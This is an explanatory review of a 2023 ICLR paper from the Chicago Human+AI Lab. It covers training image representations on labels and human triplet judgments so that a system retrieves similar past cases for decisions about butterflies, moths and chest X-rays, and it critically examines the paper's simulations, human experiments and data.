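# Learning human-compatible representations for case-based decision support: the Chicago Human+AI Lab's 2023 paper

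## Showing people similar cases: the idea and its gap before 2022

Case-based decision support helps a person decide about a new case by showing similar past cases with known answers. Someone unsure about a chest X-ray might compare it with one from a patient with pneumonia and one from a healthy patient. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023, Han Liu, Yizhou Tian, Chacha Chen, Shi Feng, Yuxin Chen and Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago study how a computer should pick those past cases. An image model trained only to give correct labels may place two pictures close together although people find them quite different, so they trained a model on both labels and people's judgments of which pictures look alike. They claim that people find the examples it retrieves more similar to the new case,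 and that people who see these examples classify butterflies, moths and chest X-rays more accurately.

The paper comes from the Chicago Human+AI Lab, Chenhao Tan's research group. Tan joined the University of Chicago in January 2021, according to the university's *Assistant Professor Chenhao Tan Receives Sloan Research Fellowship*. The lab's stated goal is to build "the best AI for humans", partly through explanations that help people and models work together. Several of the paper's authors have since turned to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on questions that people find hard to check. Chacha Chen's publication list includes a 2026 conference paper on it.

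### Cases as memory, cases as evidence

Janet Kolodner proposed the idea before modern image models existed, in *Improving Human Decision Making through Case-Based Decision Aiding* (*AI Magazine*, 1991). (The magazine's online record and the Chicago paper both spell the name "Kolodneer".) Psychologists had observed that people often solve a new problem by analogy with an old one, and that they use analogies well but do not always remember the right ones. Computers are good at retrieving stored cases, so Kolodner proposed that the machine supply past cases and the person use them to guide the decision.

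Liu and colleagues separate two uses of similar past cases in classification. In justification, the system predicts a label and shows the most similar past case with that label as a reason to accept the prediction. In neutral support, the system withholds its prediction and shows the most similar past case from each class, and the person can choose the label of whichever looks more like the new case. Liu and colleagues value leaving the decision with the person for its own sake. They do not treat human accuracy as the only goal, because a system could push people towards an answer by deliberately showing a dissimilar example from the other class.

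Tan had tried neutral support before, with discouraging results. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowdworkers to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. The data held 800 genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and 800 that paid writers had made up. A linear classifier got 87% of the test reviews right. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews apiece. Those without help were right 51.1% of the time, which is about chance. Another group saw, next to each review, the most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive one, but any improvement over the unaided group was not statistically significant.

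Accuracy rose to 61.9% when participants saw the classifier's predicted label, and to 69.7% when they saw the label and the two examples. It is hard to attribute the further rise to the content of the examples, because participants in the same study also followed the machine more often when it highlighted random words beside its prediction. Almost any extra material may have made the prediction more persuasive. Lai and Tan suggest that examples alone had a weak effect because reading two more reviews is tiring and people find it hard to judge how similar two texts are. The group shown only examples did take the longest, 14.4 minutes on average. But Lai and Tan never varied how the computer measured similarity, so we can't tell from their result whether examples are weak in general or these were poorly chosen.

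### How a model finds a similar case

A neural network that classifies images turns each picture, layer by layer, into a list of numbers, and its last step computes the class from that list. The list is the model's representation of the picture. Write g(x) for the list that belongs to picture x, and gₖ(x) for its k-th number. The distance between a new picture x and a past picture x′ is then the ordinary straight-line distance, taken over all the numbers at once:

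d(x, x′) = √( Σₖ (gₖ(x) − gₖ(x′))² )

The computer finds the nearest neighbour by calculating this distance for every past picture and choosing the closest one. For justification, it searches only the past pictures with the predicted label, while for neutral support it searches each class separately.

Training on labels alone does little to make these distances match what people see. The usual training penalty is high when the network gives a picture's correct class a low probability, and it never compares two pictures. A network can therefore put a small brown butterfly beside a large blue one without raising the penalty, provided that both land well inside the butterfly region. The network may also separate the classes by features that people ignore or cannot make out. Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of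 Similarity*, note that such classifiers rely on texture and local detail, while overall shape has more influence on people.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of butterflies and moths. They took a highly accurate network that represents each picture with 512 numbers and plotted these representations in two dimensions, where the two classes separate cleanly. However, the test picture they marked on the plot does not look much like its nearest neighbour. A second network, trained only on human similarity judgments, retrieved a picture that looks much more like the test picture. This single chosen example shows that the mismatch can happen, but not how often.

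Liu and colleagues object to having the accurate network make the prediction and the second network choose the examples, because the examples would then have nothing to do with how the prediction was made. A person would see a convincing match and mistake it for the model's reason, which the researchers call persuasion rather than justification. They therefore aim for a single representation that both separates the classes and ranks pictures by similarity roughly as people would. They expect some trade-off, since the representation that classifies best may not be the one that best matches human judgments of similarity.

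### Measuring what looks alike to people

The direct way to measure perceived similarity is to show a person two pictures and ask for a rating, say from 0 to 10, but each rating depends partly on the ones the person gave just before it. Attarian and colleagues point out that comparisons are usually more reliable than ratings, even though each one appears to carry less information. In a comparison called a triplet judgment, a person sees a reference image and two candidates and picks the candidate that looks more like the reference, without having to decide what a number on a scale means. The answer also has the form that retrieval needs, because finding a nearest neighbour depends only on which distance is smaller.

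A set of 200 images has nearly four million possible triplets, too many to ask people about, so researchers collect judgments on a small sample and use a model to predict the rest. They can also collect several triplets with one question. If a person picks the two images out of eight that are most similar to a reference image, each of those two is judged more similar to it than each of the other six, which gives twelve triplets.

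Psychologists have long turned similarity data into maps of this kind. Multidimensional scaling, which is more than half a century old, places a fixed set of items so that more similar ones lie closer together. But it does not place items that nobody has judged, and a decision aid constantly has to handle new pictures. A neural network is an attractive starting point because it produces a representation for any picture.

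### Earlier work with human similarity data

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, set out to measure how far existing networks already agree with people. They collected six sets of 120 photographs, covering animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. More than 1,200 people rated pairs within each set from 0 to 10, which gave 428,400 ratings in all. The model of similarity was simple. For images i and j with features fᵢₖ and fⱼₖ,

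sᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ fᵢₖ fⱼₖ

When every weight wₖ is one, this is the network's own similarity. Peterson and colleagues then fitted the weights to the human ratings without changing the network.

Reweighting the features raised the share of variance in the ratings that they explained from 58% to 84% for animals and from 19% to 67% for furniture. These tests held out pairs of images, so a single image could appear in both training and test pairs. When the researchers held out whole images, the reweighted figures fell to 74% for animals and 35% for furniture. Weights fitted to one kind of object also transferred badly to another. Those fitted to animals explained 2% of the variance for furniture. Fitting five sets together and testing on the sixth gave between 53% and 63%, so the breadth of the human data matters a good deal.

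Peterson and colleagues also tested whether the reweighted similarities mattered for behaviour. They clustered new images using either the original or the reweighted similarities, then had people learn the clusters as categories by trial and error. People learned the reweighted ones more easily. This is evidence that a representation closer to human similarity judgments can make a classification task easier for people, although the categories came from the clustering and had no independent right answer.

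Attarian and colleagues replaced ratings with triplets and used a more general measure of similarity. Their data were 112,784 triplet judgments of bird photographs, thirteen of each of sixteen species. They computed the similarity between a query q and a reference r as zqᵀWzᵣ, where z is the network's representation and W is a table of weights. Peterson and colleagues had allowed weights only on the diagonal of W, which stretches or shrinks each feature separately, while a full table can also mix features. The unmodified network predicted 67.8% of the human choices, the method of Peterson and colleagues 78.0%, and the best full table 90.3%. Accuracy was lower on images not used in training.

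The best table was also asymmetric, so the similarity of X to Y could differ from that of Y to X. People judge similarity this way too. In the paper's example, North Korea may seem more similar to China than China does to North Korea. An ordinary distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot express this difference. Liu and colleagues still chose an ordinary distance, and they list the choice among the limits of their method.

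Neither of these studies helped anyone to make a decision. Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, made the decision itself the target of training. A network turns each problem into something a person can look at, such as a scatterplot, and the person decides. Training should then adjust the network to reduce the person's errors, but nobody can differentiate through a human being, so the method fits a stand-in model to people's answers. It alternates between three steps:

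1. People make decisions from the current pictures.
2. The stand-in model learns to predict those decisions.
3. The network changes its pictures so that the stand-in model decides better.

In the main test with scatterplots, each problem was a cloud of 40 points in three dimensions that formed an X or an O when seen from the right angle. Twelve computer science students labelled 15 plots in each of five rounds, and the system adjusted the angle between rounds. Their average accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the last. Because the same students did the rounds in order, practice may account for part of the gain, though they received no feedback on their answers. The earlier paper also remarked that the starting view could be unreadable to people even when a machine classifier was fully accurate from it. The Chicago paper later made much the same complaint about classifiers.

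### Was the gap real?

Liu and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, no earlier work on AI explanations "examines the role of representations in choosing the nearest neighbors". Read narrowly, the claim holds for these studies. Lai and Tan showed people nearest neighbours but used only one measure of similarity. Peterson and colleagues improved the measure, as did Attarian and colleagues, but neither group used it to retrieve labelled examples for someone making a decision. Hilgard and colleagues trained a representation for human decisions, but the students in their study saw a drawing of the representation and no past cases.

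The component ideas all existed before 2022, however, and the Chicago paper cites none of the last three studies. A reader who knew only its reference list would overestimate how much the paper differs from earlier work, especially that of Hilgard and colleagues, who had already argued that making a model accurate and making it useful to people require different training.

A closer precedent may be *Improving human-machine cooperative classification via cognitive theories of similarity*, an earlier paper by Brett Roads and Michael Mozer that is cited in *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings* (2020). Judging by its title, it applied psychological models of similarity to classification done jointly by people and machines, which is very nearly the problem that Liu and colleagues call novel. They do not cite it either. Their firmer claim to novelty is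 that they train one network on labels and triplets together, so the same representation is used to make the prediction and choose the examples.

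## The 2022 method and its tests on a simulated person

Liu and colleagues first presented the method at a 2022 workshop of ICML, another machine-learning conference, under the title *Towards Effective Case-Based Decision Support with Human-Compatible Representations*. They report only experiments with people in the workshop abstract, but in the ICLR abstract they also report experiments on artificial data, in which a formula simulates the person. Because they wrote the formula, they know exactly which pictures look alike to the simulated person, which nobody knows about a real person.

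### The network

The method starts from ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network already trained to classify photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The network condenses each picture into 512 numbers. A small added layer, the projection head, turns these into a final representation of either 50 or 512 numbers. A classifier computes the probability of each class from this representation. The method uses the straight-line distance between two representations both to train the network and to retrieve past cases.

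Liu and colleagues took the projection head from *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), in which Ting Chen, Simon Kornblith and colleagues trained networks to recognise altered copies of the same picture. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues found that a simple classifier scored more than ten percentage points higher when trained on the layer before the head than on the head's output. They suspected that the head had learned to discard information about how a picture had been altered. Liu and colleagues nevertheless use the head's output, which is reasonable because they train the distances in it directly on human judgments. In preliminary tests, they also found that the last layer before the classifier worked best.

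### The training objective

Training minimises a weighted sum of two penalties, one for wrong labels and one for disagreeing with people about similarity:

L = λ · Σ [ −log p(y | x) ] + (1 − λ) · Σ max( d(r, +) − d(r, −) + 1, 0 )

The first sum is the cross-entropy over labelled images, where p(y | x) is the probability the network gives to the correct class y of image x. The second sum runs over triplet judgments, where r is the reference image, + is the candidate the person picked as more similar, − is the other candidate, and d is the distance between two representations. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two sums.

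The second penalty is the triplet margin loss. Balntas, Riba and colleagues (2016), in *Learning local feature descriptors with triplets and shallow convolutional neural networks*, used it to match small patches of photographs. Each triplet had two patches showing the same physical point from different viewpoints and a third showing another point, with no human judgment involved. They also tried a loss based on the ratio of the two distances, but it overfitted and did poorly at finding nearest neighbours, which a case-based aid has to do.

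One step with invented numbers shows how the penalties combine. Suppose the network gives the right class of a picture a probability of 0.9. In one triplet, the picked candidate lies at a distance of 2.0 from the reference and the other candidate at 2.4. With λ = 0.5 and natural logarithms:

- Cross-entropy: −log 0.9 ≈ 0.105
- Triplet margin loss: max(2.0 − 2.4 + 1, 0) = 0.6
- Total: 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 0.353

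The network already ranks the two candidates as the person did, but the triplet term is zero only when the gap between their distances is at least 1. Training therefore moves the picked candidate closer to the reference and the other one further away. At distances of 1.8 and 2.8, for example, the triplet term is zero and the total falls to about 0.053. That triplet then stops influencing the network unless the gap falls below 1 again. If the starting distances had been swapped, the triplet term would have been 1.4.

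The network could also widen the gap by stretching the whole space. Multiplying every distance by 2.5 turns 2.0 and 2.4 into 5.0 and 6.0, which removes the penalty without changing any ranking. But stretching increases the penalty for every triplet in the wrong order, so the network still has to learn the order.

With λ = 1, the triplet term vanishes, leaving an ordinary classifier that supplies the label-only representation. With λ = 0, only the triplet term remains, as in the model of Balntas and colleagues. This gives the triplet-only representation but no classifier. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for the human-compatible representation.

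The two penalties can conflict. A person may judge a reference butterfly to be more similar to a moth than to another butterfly, which Liu and colleagues call a class-inconsistent triplet. The triplet term then pulls the butterfly and the moth together, while the cross-entropy term pushes their classes apart. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained a version on a filtered set with all such triplets removed.

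### Why one representation, and two ways to use it

Liu and colleagues use one representation for both prediction and retrieval so that each example is interpretable and faithful. An example is interpretable if a person sees it as similar to the new case, and faithful if it is close to the new case in the model's representation.

Sharing a representation only partly achieves faithfulness. The classifier computes the class from the new picture's representation without using any past case, so the nearest neighbour is not the reason for the prediction. Their worry that examples from a separate similarity model would persuade rather than justify also applies mainly when the person sees a prediction. Neutral support doesn't show a prediction, so the examples could not misrepresent the reasons for it. The argument for a single representation then depends on whether it helps people more than a separate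 model does.

Liu and colleagues also test persuasive support, which shows the nearest example of the predicted class beside the farthest example of the other class. If distances in the representation match the similarity people perceive, the first example will look very similar to the new case and the second very different, so people will tend to choose the predicted class even when the prediction is wrong. They think this is likely to cause over-reliance and may be unethical in practice, so they use persuasive support only to check whether the distances match human perception.

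### The simulated person and the insects

For the simulation, the researchers generated 2,000 drawings of two fictional insects, Vespula and Weevil. Adish Singla, Ilija Bogunovic and colleagues had used insects with the same names in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (2014). Both papers used artificial pictures because they allow controlled experiments. The Chicago insects vary in head size, body size, tail length and texture. A Weevil has a medium-sized head and a medium-sized body, and every other combination is a Vespula. Tail length and texture don't affect the class. The researchers used 60% of the drawings for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

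The simulated person judges the distance between insects a and b as

d(a, b) = √( Σᵢ wᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² )

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of the i-th feature and wᵢ is the attention that the person pays to it. By changing the weights, the researchers could make someone who notices all four features, or someone who sees only tails and texture. They measured how well each set of weights suits the task with the task alignment score, which is how often this person would classify an insect correctly by copying the label of the past case that looks nearest. For each set of weights they generated 40,000 triplet judgments, and the same simulated person then used the examples to classify the test insects.

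The table gives the person's accuracy under neutral support. The weights are for the two useful features first and the two useless ones second.

| Task alignment score | Weights | Label-only | Triplet-only | Human-compatible, filtered | Human-compatible, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 75.3% | 56.8% | 75.9% | 60.3% |
| 80% | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 89.9% | 77.5% | 90.1% | 80.1% |
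| 83% | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 89.6% | 80.7% | 92.8% | 84.8% |
| 92% | 1, 256, 256, 256 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 94.9% | 88.0% |
| 92.5% | 256, 1, 256, 256 | 90.1% | 87.7% | 95.5% | 88.0% |
| 100% | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 92.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues' main results use the filtered version. Both it and the label-only network classify these insects with essentially perfect accuracy, so better classification cannot explain the differences in the table. But triplet accuracy is about 97% for the human-compatible representation and 67% for the label-only one.

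The filtered human-compatible representation has the highest accuracy in every row, although the triplet-only one ties with it in the last row. Its lead over the label-only representation is less than one percentage point at task alignment scores of 50% and 80%. The lead is larger at 83% and 92%, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The intervals are separate only at 92.5% and 100%, and barely so at 92.5%. So in this simulation the method clearly helps a person whose sense of similarity already suits the task, but does little for one who looks at the wrong features.

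The gap is much wider in head-to-head comparisons, where the simulated person sees one retrieved example from each representation and picks the one that looks more like the test insect. The researchers ran separate comparisons for the nearest example in the predicted class and the nearest in the other class. *Empowering Humans with Machines*, Liu's 2024 doctoral dissertation, which includes the study, explains this distinction. For the predicted class, the person preferred the human-compatible example 91.7% of the time at a task alignment score of 50%, and 80.8% at 100%. For the other class, the figure was between 91.6% and 97.0%. The drop for the predicted class makes sense because when similarity and class go together, a network trained on labels also learns some of the person's sense of similarity.

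Under persuasive support, the simulated person reached 100% accuracy at every setting with the human-compatible representation. With the label-only representation, accuracy was between 70.4% and 91.9%, about the same as under neutral support. The label-only representation's farthest example from the other class evidently helped the person no more than its nearest one, so its distances across classes meant little to them. But persuasive support is an easy test, since the human-compatible representation still gave 100% when the researchers cut the number of triplets from 20,000 to 312, while its accuracy under neutral support fell towards the label-only level.

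The triplet-only results for persuasive support are hard to interpret. They lie between 86% and 91% at every score below 100%, but a representation that predicts 97% of the person's choices should come very close to 100% if the procedure starts from the correct label. The triplet-only model has no classifier, and Liu and colleagues do not say which label they treated as its prediction.

Changing λ to 0.2 or 0.8 made no consistent difference. At a task alignment score of 92%, accuracy under neutral support was 93.5% with λ = 0.2 and 96.0% with λ = 0.8, but at a score of 80%, λ = 0.2 gave the higher accuracy. Some intervals in these extra tests are too wide to be useful. One result is 74.0% plus or minus 54 percentage points, which suggests the researchers trained each network only a few times.

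They also repeated the simulation with a straight line separating the two species. At a task alignment score of 84%, neutral support gave 91.1% with the human-compatible representation, 79.2% with the label-only one and 77.0% with the triplet-only one. The method therefore works with more than one rule for telling the insects apart. Its classification accuracy was slightly lower here, at 97.8% against 99.3% for the label-only network, the kind of trade-off Liu and colleagues had expected.

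### Why perfect alignment is not enough

It may seem odd that the triplet-only representation, which matches the simulated person's judgments best, helps this person least at most settings. Liu and colleagues conclude that a representation learned only from similarity judgments is ineffective for decision support. A short argument that they do not make explains the result better. Suppose that a representation orders all past cases exactly as the person does:

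1. Neutral support then shows the case from each class that looks nearest to the person.
2. The person copies the label of whichever of the two looks nearer.
3. That case is also the one that looks nearest among all past cases.
4. The person is therefore right exactly as often as the task alignment score.

A perfectly aligned representation can do no better than the task alignment score, because it shows people the cases they would have chosen themselves. The triplet-only column roughly follows this rule, staying within seven percentage points of the score at every setting and reaching 100% when the score does. In that last row it also beats the label-only representation, contrary to the paper's claim that the label-only one consistently does better.

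To beat the score, a representation has to depart from the person's view of which cases look similar. Suppose the person would get a test insect wrong because the past case that looks most like it belongs to the wrong class. Every case from the right class looks less similar, so the person will reach the right answer only if the representation leaves out the misleading case and shows another from the wrong class that looks less like the test insect. The label-only representation must often do this by accident, because it brings a person who sees only tails and texture to 75.3% accuracy, while the same person would be right half the time with the nearest-looking cases.

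This complicates the idea of neutral support. Liu and colleagues reject deliberately showing a dissimilar example to push someone towards an answer, yet whenever neutral support corrects a mistake of this kind, the example it shows from the wrong class is not the most similar-looking one. The two policies still differ because neutral support applies the same distance to both classes and does not depend on the prediction. But people who use it may not be seeing the most similar-looking example from each class.

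### How much depends on filtering

Filtering raises the accuracy of the human-compatible representation above that of the label-only one. When trained on all the triplets, the human-compatible representation is less accurate than the label-only one at every task alignment score except 100%. The shortfall is about 15 percentage points at a score of 50%, but less than 2 at 92%, which is within the margin of uncertainty. The unfiltered accuracies are also close to the task alignment score, as expected for a representation that has learned to judge similarity as the person does.

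Liu and colleagues describe filtering as removing "human noise". The simulated person answers every question exactly according to the formula, so there is no noise to remove. The discarded triplets are accurate reports that an insect of the other species looks more similar. Filtering removes the cases in which appearance and class disagree, which are the cases that mislead this person. It also slightly weakens the match with the person's judgments. At a task alignment score of 92%, the person preferred the human-compatible example from the other class to the label-only one 99.1% of the time without filtering and 95.8% with it. At some other settings, filtering barely changed this figure.

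Filtering uses the labels to decide which triplets to keep, so it might simply give the network extra information about the classes. The researchers tested this at a task alignment score of 92% by generating 40,000 new triplets of each of two other kinds.

For label-derived triplets, Liu and colleagues ignored the simulated person and counted any insect of the reference's species as more similar to it than any insect of the other species. Accuracy under neutral support was 72.3%, compared with 89.7% for the label-only representation. In head-to-head comparisons for the predicted class, the simulated person preferred the resulting examples to the label-only ones 50.9% of the time, which is about chance. The researchers suspect overfitting. Another possible reason is that such triplets pull all members of a species together without setting any order among them, and retrieval depends on that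 order.

For same-class triplets, the researchers kept the person's judgments but used only pairs of candidates from the same species. A choice between two Weevils cannot show whether the reference is a Weevil or a Vespula. Accuracy was 96.0% with neutral support, slightly above the filtered version's 94.9%, and 99.8% with persuasive support.

The same-class result is good evidence that filtering does not work by adding label information, at least in the one setting tested. The network still learns the classes from the cross-entropy term, and the person only has to judge which members of a species look alike. The result also suggests that researchers who already know the labels could collect the data more simply by asking people to compare only candidates of the same class, which would avoid class-inconsistent triplets.

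## The 2022 experiments with people

In 2022, Liu and colleagues tested the method with people recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers pay participants in online studies. Participants had to live in the United States but did not need expertise in insects or medicine. Each participant either judged which pictures look alike, classified pictures with the help of examples, or directly compared examples from two representations.

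### Butterflies, moths and chest X-rays

The insect study ran in April and May. The researchers used 200 ImageNet photographs of two kinds of butterfly (peacock and ringlet) and two kinds of moth, and set 40 aside for testing. Eighty people answered 50 triplet questions each, for a total of 4,000 judgments. Both candidates in a question came from the training images, since a decision aid can retrieve only those. About 16% of the judgments were class-inconsistent.

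The classification test had five conditions with 30 people in each. Everyone classified all 40 test images. Beside each one, they saw two labelled training images, one of a butterfly and one of a moth. In four conditions, the researchers chose these examples by neutral or persuasive support, using either the human-compatible or the label-only representation. In the fifth, they drew one example at random from each class. Nobody saw a model's prediction. The median participant finished in 3 minutes 53 seconds, or less than six seconds per question.

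The X-ray study followed in September. It used 3,166 chest X-rays, half labelled normal and half pneumonia. In a pilot, people had tired more quickly when comparing X-rays, so 100 people answered only 20 triplet questions each. About 21% of their 2,000 judgments were class-inconsistent. Participants first saw a short lesson on where the lungs and heart appear in an X-ray, then had to pass a multiple-choice question on what to examine. Of the 296 people recruited for the classification test, 34 failed that question and 10 failed later attention checks. That left 252, or about 50 per condition if they were divided evenly.

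### How accurately people classified

| Examples shown | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Random, one from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Neutral support, label-only | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Neutral support, human-compatible | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Persuasive support, label-only | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Persuasive support, human-compatible | 97.8% | 90.0% |

In their abstract, Liu and colleagues report improvements of 17.8% for insects and 13.2% for X-rays. These are percentage-point gains for neutral support from the human-compatible representation over random examples. The gains over the label-only representation are larger, at 34.8 points for insects and 15.3 for X-rays, because that representation did worse than random examples on both tasks.

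The differences between the two representations are far too large to be explained by which people happened to take part. For neutral support, the p-value is 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ on insects and 2 × 10⁻⁸ on X-rays. But these tests account only for variation among participants. In the insect study, all 30 people in a condition saw the same 40 test images with the same examples, retrieved by a single trained network. The p-values are therefore good evidence that another 30 people would produce the same result, but much weaker evidence that it would hold with other insects or a retrained network. The researchers also trained several networks of each kind and kept the ones that did best on the test data, which makes an independent replication more valuable.

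### Why random insects helped more than similar ones

People did 17 points worse with the nearest insects under the label-only representation than with random ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the nearest ones were confusing, but they do not say why.

A rough calculation explains the score for random examples. Suppose the two kinds of insect in each class are equally common, and people pick an example of the same kind as the test image whenever they see one. A random example from the correct class will be of the same kind half the time, and the person will then be right. Otherwise neither example matches, so the person guesses, and half of those guesses are right. That gives 50% + 25% = 75%, close to the 77.5% people achieved.

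People would do much worse than this only if the examples misled them, and the results for persuasive support suggest that the example from the other class did. With the label-only representation, neutral and persuasive support show the same example from the predicted class and differ only in the example from the other class. The predicted class is nearly always the right one, since the network classified 97.5% of the test images correctly. Replacing the nearest insect of the other class with the farthest raised people's accuracy from 60.5% to 79.5%. The label-only representation was evidently better at finding a moth that people could mistake for the test butterfly than at finding a butterfly that looked even more like it.

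Head-to-head comparisons barely support the idea that the human-compatible representation retrieves much better matches from the correct class. Thirty people compared the two representations' nearest examples from the predicted class for every test image, and they preferred the human-compatible one only 53.2% of the time (p = 0.041). If the label-only example had looked clearly worse for some images and equally good for the rest, 53.2% would mean that it looked worse for about 6% of them, too few to explain the 35-point gap in accuracy.

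The example from the other class could account for the rest. Perhaps the human-compatible representation showed moths that looked less like the test butterfly, so people were less likely to choose them. It would then have helped by leaving out misleading cases, as it could in the simulation. However, the researchers' test with a simulated person suggests the opposite. For this task they used a triplet-only network in place of a person, and by its measure, the human-compatible example from the other class was more similar to the test image 97.5% of the time. The network learned from the same human judgments as the human-compatible representation, so it may share its mistakes. A head-to-head comparison by people would have helped to settle this, but Liu and colleagues report none for the other class.

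The stand-in also poorly predicted how accurately people would classify. The researchers used it to choose which versions to test, and settled on a filtered human-compatible representation of 50 numbers and a label-only one of 512. They chose the larger label-only baseline because it did better in simulation, with 87.5% accuracy under neutral support against 67.5% for a label-only representation of 50 numbers. The chosen human-compatible representation also scored 87.5% in simulation, but people scored 95.3% with it and 60.5% with the label-only one. The researchers describe their simulated and human results as qualitatively consistent, which is hard to accept for this comparison.

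### What produced the gain on X-rays?

There is little evidence for the obvious explanation, that the human-compatible representation learned which X-rays look alike to people. Fifty people made 20 head-to-head comparisons each and preferred its examples 51.6% of the time, not significantly different from chance (p = 0.379). Liu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 7.25 percentage points, but an interval that wide would imply a p-value of about 0.66. The published p-value fits if 7.25 points is the width of the whole interval, which would then run from about 48% to 55%. Even then, any preference for the human-compatible examples is small.

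The measurements of triplet accuracy contradict each other. In the appendix table, the scores for representations of 512 numbers are:

- Label-only: 58.8%
- Human-compatible, unfiltered: 60.2%
- Human-compatible, filtered: 56.1%
- Triplet-only, unfiltered: 61.8%

In the accompanying text, the researchers give 72.2% for the unfiltered human-compatible representation and 69.1% for the triplet-only one. They write that both kinds exceed 65%, although no score in the table reaches 62%. Liu repeated both sets of figures in the 2024 dissertation without resolving the conflict. The human-compatible representation leads the label-only one by 13 points if the text is right and by 1.4 points if the table is. The table agrees better with the head-to-head result. If a fifth of the judgments served as the test set, as with the images, each score in the table is uncertain by about five points, so the order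 of the top three is unreliable.

If the table is right, filtering may have produced the gain, which probably didn't come from a better general match with human judgments. The filtered representation has the lowest triplet accuracy of the four, but it gave the highest accuracy under neutral support in the X-ray simulation, at 80.4%, compared with 77.9% without filtering and 72.6% for the label-only representation. This fits the earlier simulation with fictional insects.

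But it is unclear whether participants in the X-ray experiment saw examples from the filtered version, because Liu and colleagues name the version they used for butterflies and moths but not for X-rays. The filtered version with 512 numbers did better in their simulation, so it would have been the natural choice. Rerunning the retrieval with each version, using their published code and data, would show how often the examples differ.

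The images themselves are another candidate. The X-rays come from a public collection that Daniel Kermany and colleagues released in 2018. According to Garcia Santa Cruz, Husch and Hertel, in *The effect of dataset confounding on predictions of deep neural networks*, the X-rays are of children aged one to five from a single medical centre in Guangzhou, China, and were graded by two specialists. They are unusually easy for networks to classify. When Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues trained one network on equal numbers of these X-rays and adult X-rays from another collection, it separated pneumonia from controls almost perfectly in the children (0.989 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) but much less well in the adults (0.770). They suspect that the children's images are more uniform.

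A less welcome reason would be that the two classes differ in ways unrelated to disease. In a 2022 comment on another pneumonia study, posted under SciProfiles' *Multi-Channel Based Image Processing Scheme for Pneumonia Identification* (2022), a reader pointed out that normal and pneumonia images in this collection have completely different sizes, and suspected that this affects other features of the images. One short comment without published measurements is weak evidence. But if sharpness or framing differs between the classes, a person could match an X-ray to the right example without looking at the lungs, which could help explain how people with no medical training reached 79.1%. Such differences would explain the advantage over the label-only representation only if the human-compatible one matched these features more closely, and nobody has tested this.

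There are smaller doubts about the data too. *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025) says some labels may be wrong, partly because viral and bacterial pneumonia look alike on an X-ray. Confusing the two would not affect the Chicago study, which puts them in one class. Liu and colleagues write that they drew 1,583 normal X-rays from a set of 5,232 images, but that set has only 1,349 according to *Chester* (2019), a paper on an X-ray prediction tool. They probably used the larger public release, which has 5,856 images according to *Ensembles of Convolutional Neural Networks models for pediatric pneumonia diagnosis* (2020). This looks like a mistake in the description and should not affect the results.

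### What the participants were asked to do

Liu and colleagues assume that people naturally choose the label of whichever example looks more similar. They could not test this in their experiments because they told participants to choose that way. Liu's dissertation reproduces the instructions, which ask participants to classify the test image by "determining which reference image looks the most similar" to it. The question on each screen was also about similarity, and the class names appeared in brackets under the two examples, so someone could complete the whole study without thinking about butterflies, moths or pneumonia.

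The accuracy figures therefore measure how often the example from the correct class looks more similar to the new case than the one from the other class. This is a fair test of the retrieved examples but weaker evidence about decision support in practice, where people have their own knowledge and may notice that an example resembles the new case in an irrelevant way. A doctor might reject a close visual match because the two patients differ in age or symptoms.

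No participants classified the images without examples, so the study cannot establish how much any of the examples helped. Many people know something about butterflies and moths, and participants could also learn from the 80 labelled examples shown over the 40 questions. They might even have done better with no help than with the label-only examples. The study can still compare the two representations, but the claim that such examples support decisions depends on a comparison with unaided participants.

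The researchers also had no condition in which people saw the model's prediction. Their label-only networks were right on 97.5% of the insects and 97.3% of the X-rays. Someone who copied the X-ray network's answers would have beaten the average participant with neutral support by 18 percentage points. Liu and colleagues withheld the prediction on principle, but they measured only the benefit of that choice, not its drawbacks. Persuasive support comes closer to showing the prediction. With the human-compatible representation, it brought people's accuracy on insects to 97.8%, about the same as the network's.

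The researchers also left the triplet-only representation out of the human studies because it cannot predict a class and so, they write, cannot pick examples from the right and wrong classes. That is true of persuasive support, but neutral support needs only the known labels of the past cases, and the researchers did test the triplet-only representation this way on their simulated person. Including it in the human studies would have shown whether people do better with one representation trained on labels and similarity together than with a separate model of similarity, which bears on the main argument for the method.

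### The researchers' own reservations

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may spend less time on the task than experts and may judge similarity by the most noticeable features. People without medical training may also miss the part of an X-ray that matters. The short lesson was meant to reduce this problem, but knowing where the lungs are is not enough to recognize pneumonia.

The experiments covered only two classes, with one example shown from each. When a new case lies near the boundary between the classes, the nearest examples from both sides may look too similar to it for a person to tell them apart. The researchers suggest showing more distant examples in such cases. This would help people where they most need support, but it would also give the designer more influence over the answer, which neutral support was supposed to avoid. The researchers also recognise that the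 two close examples used in their present method don't show how varied or common each class is, and may leave people with a distorted picture of the data.

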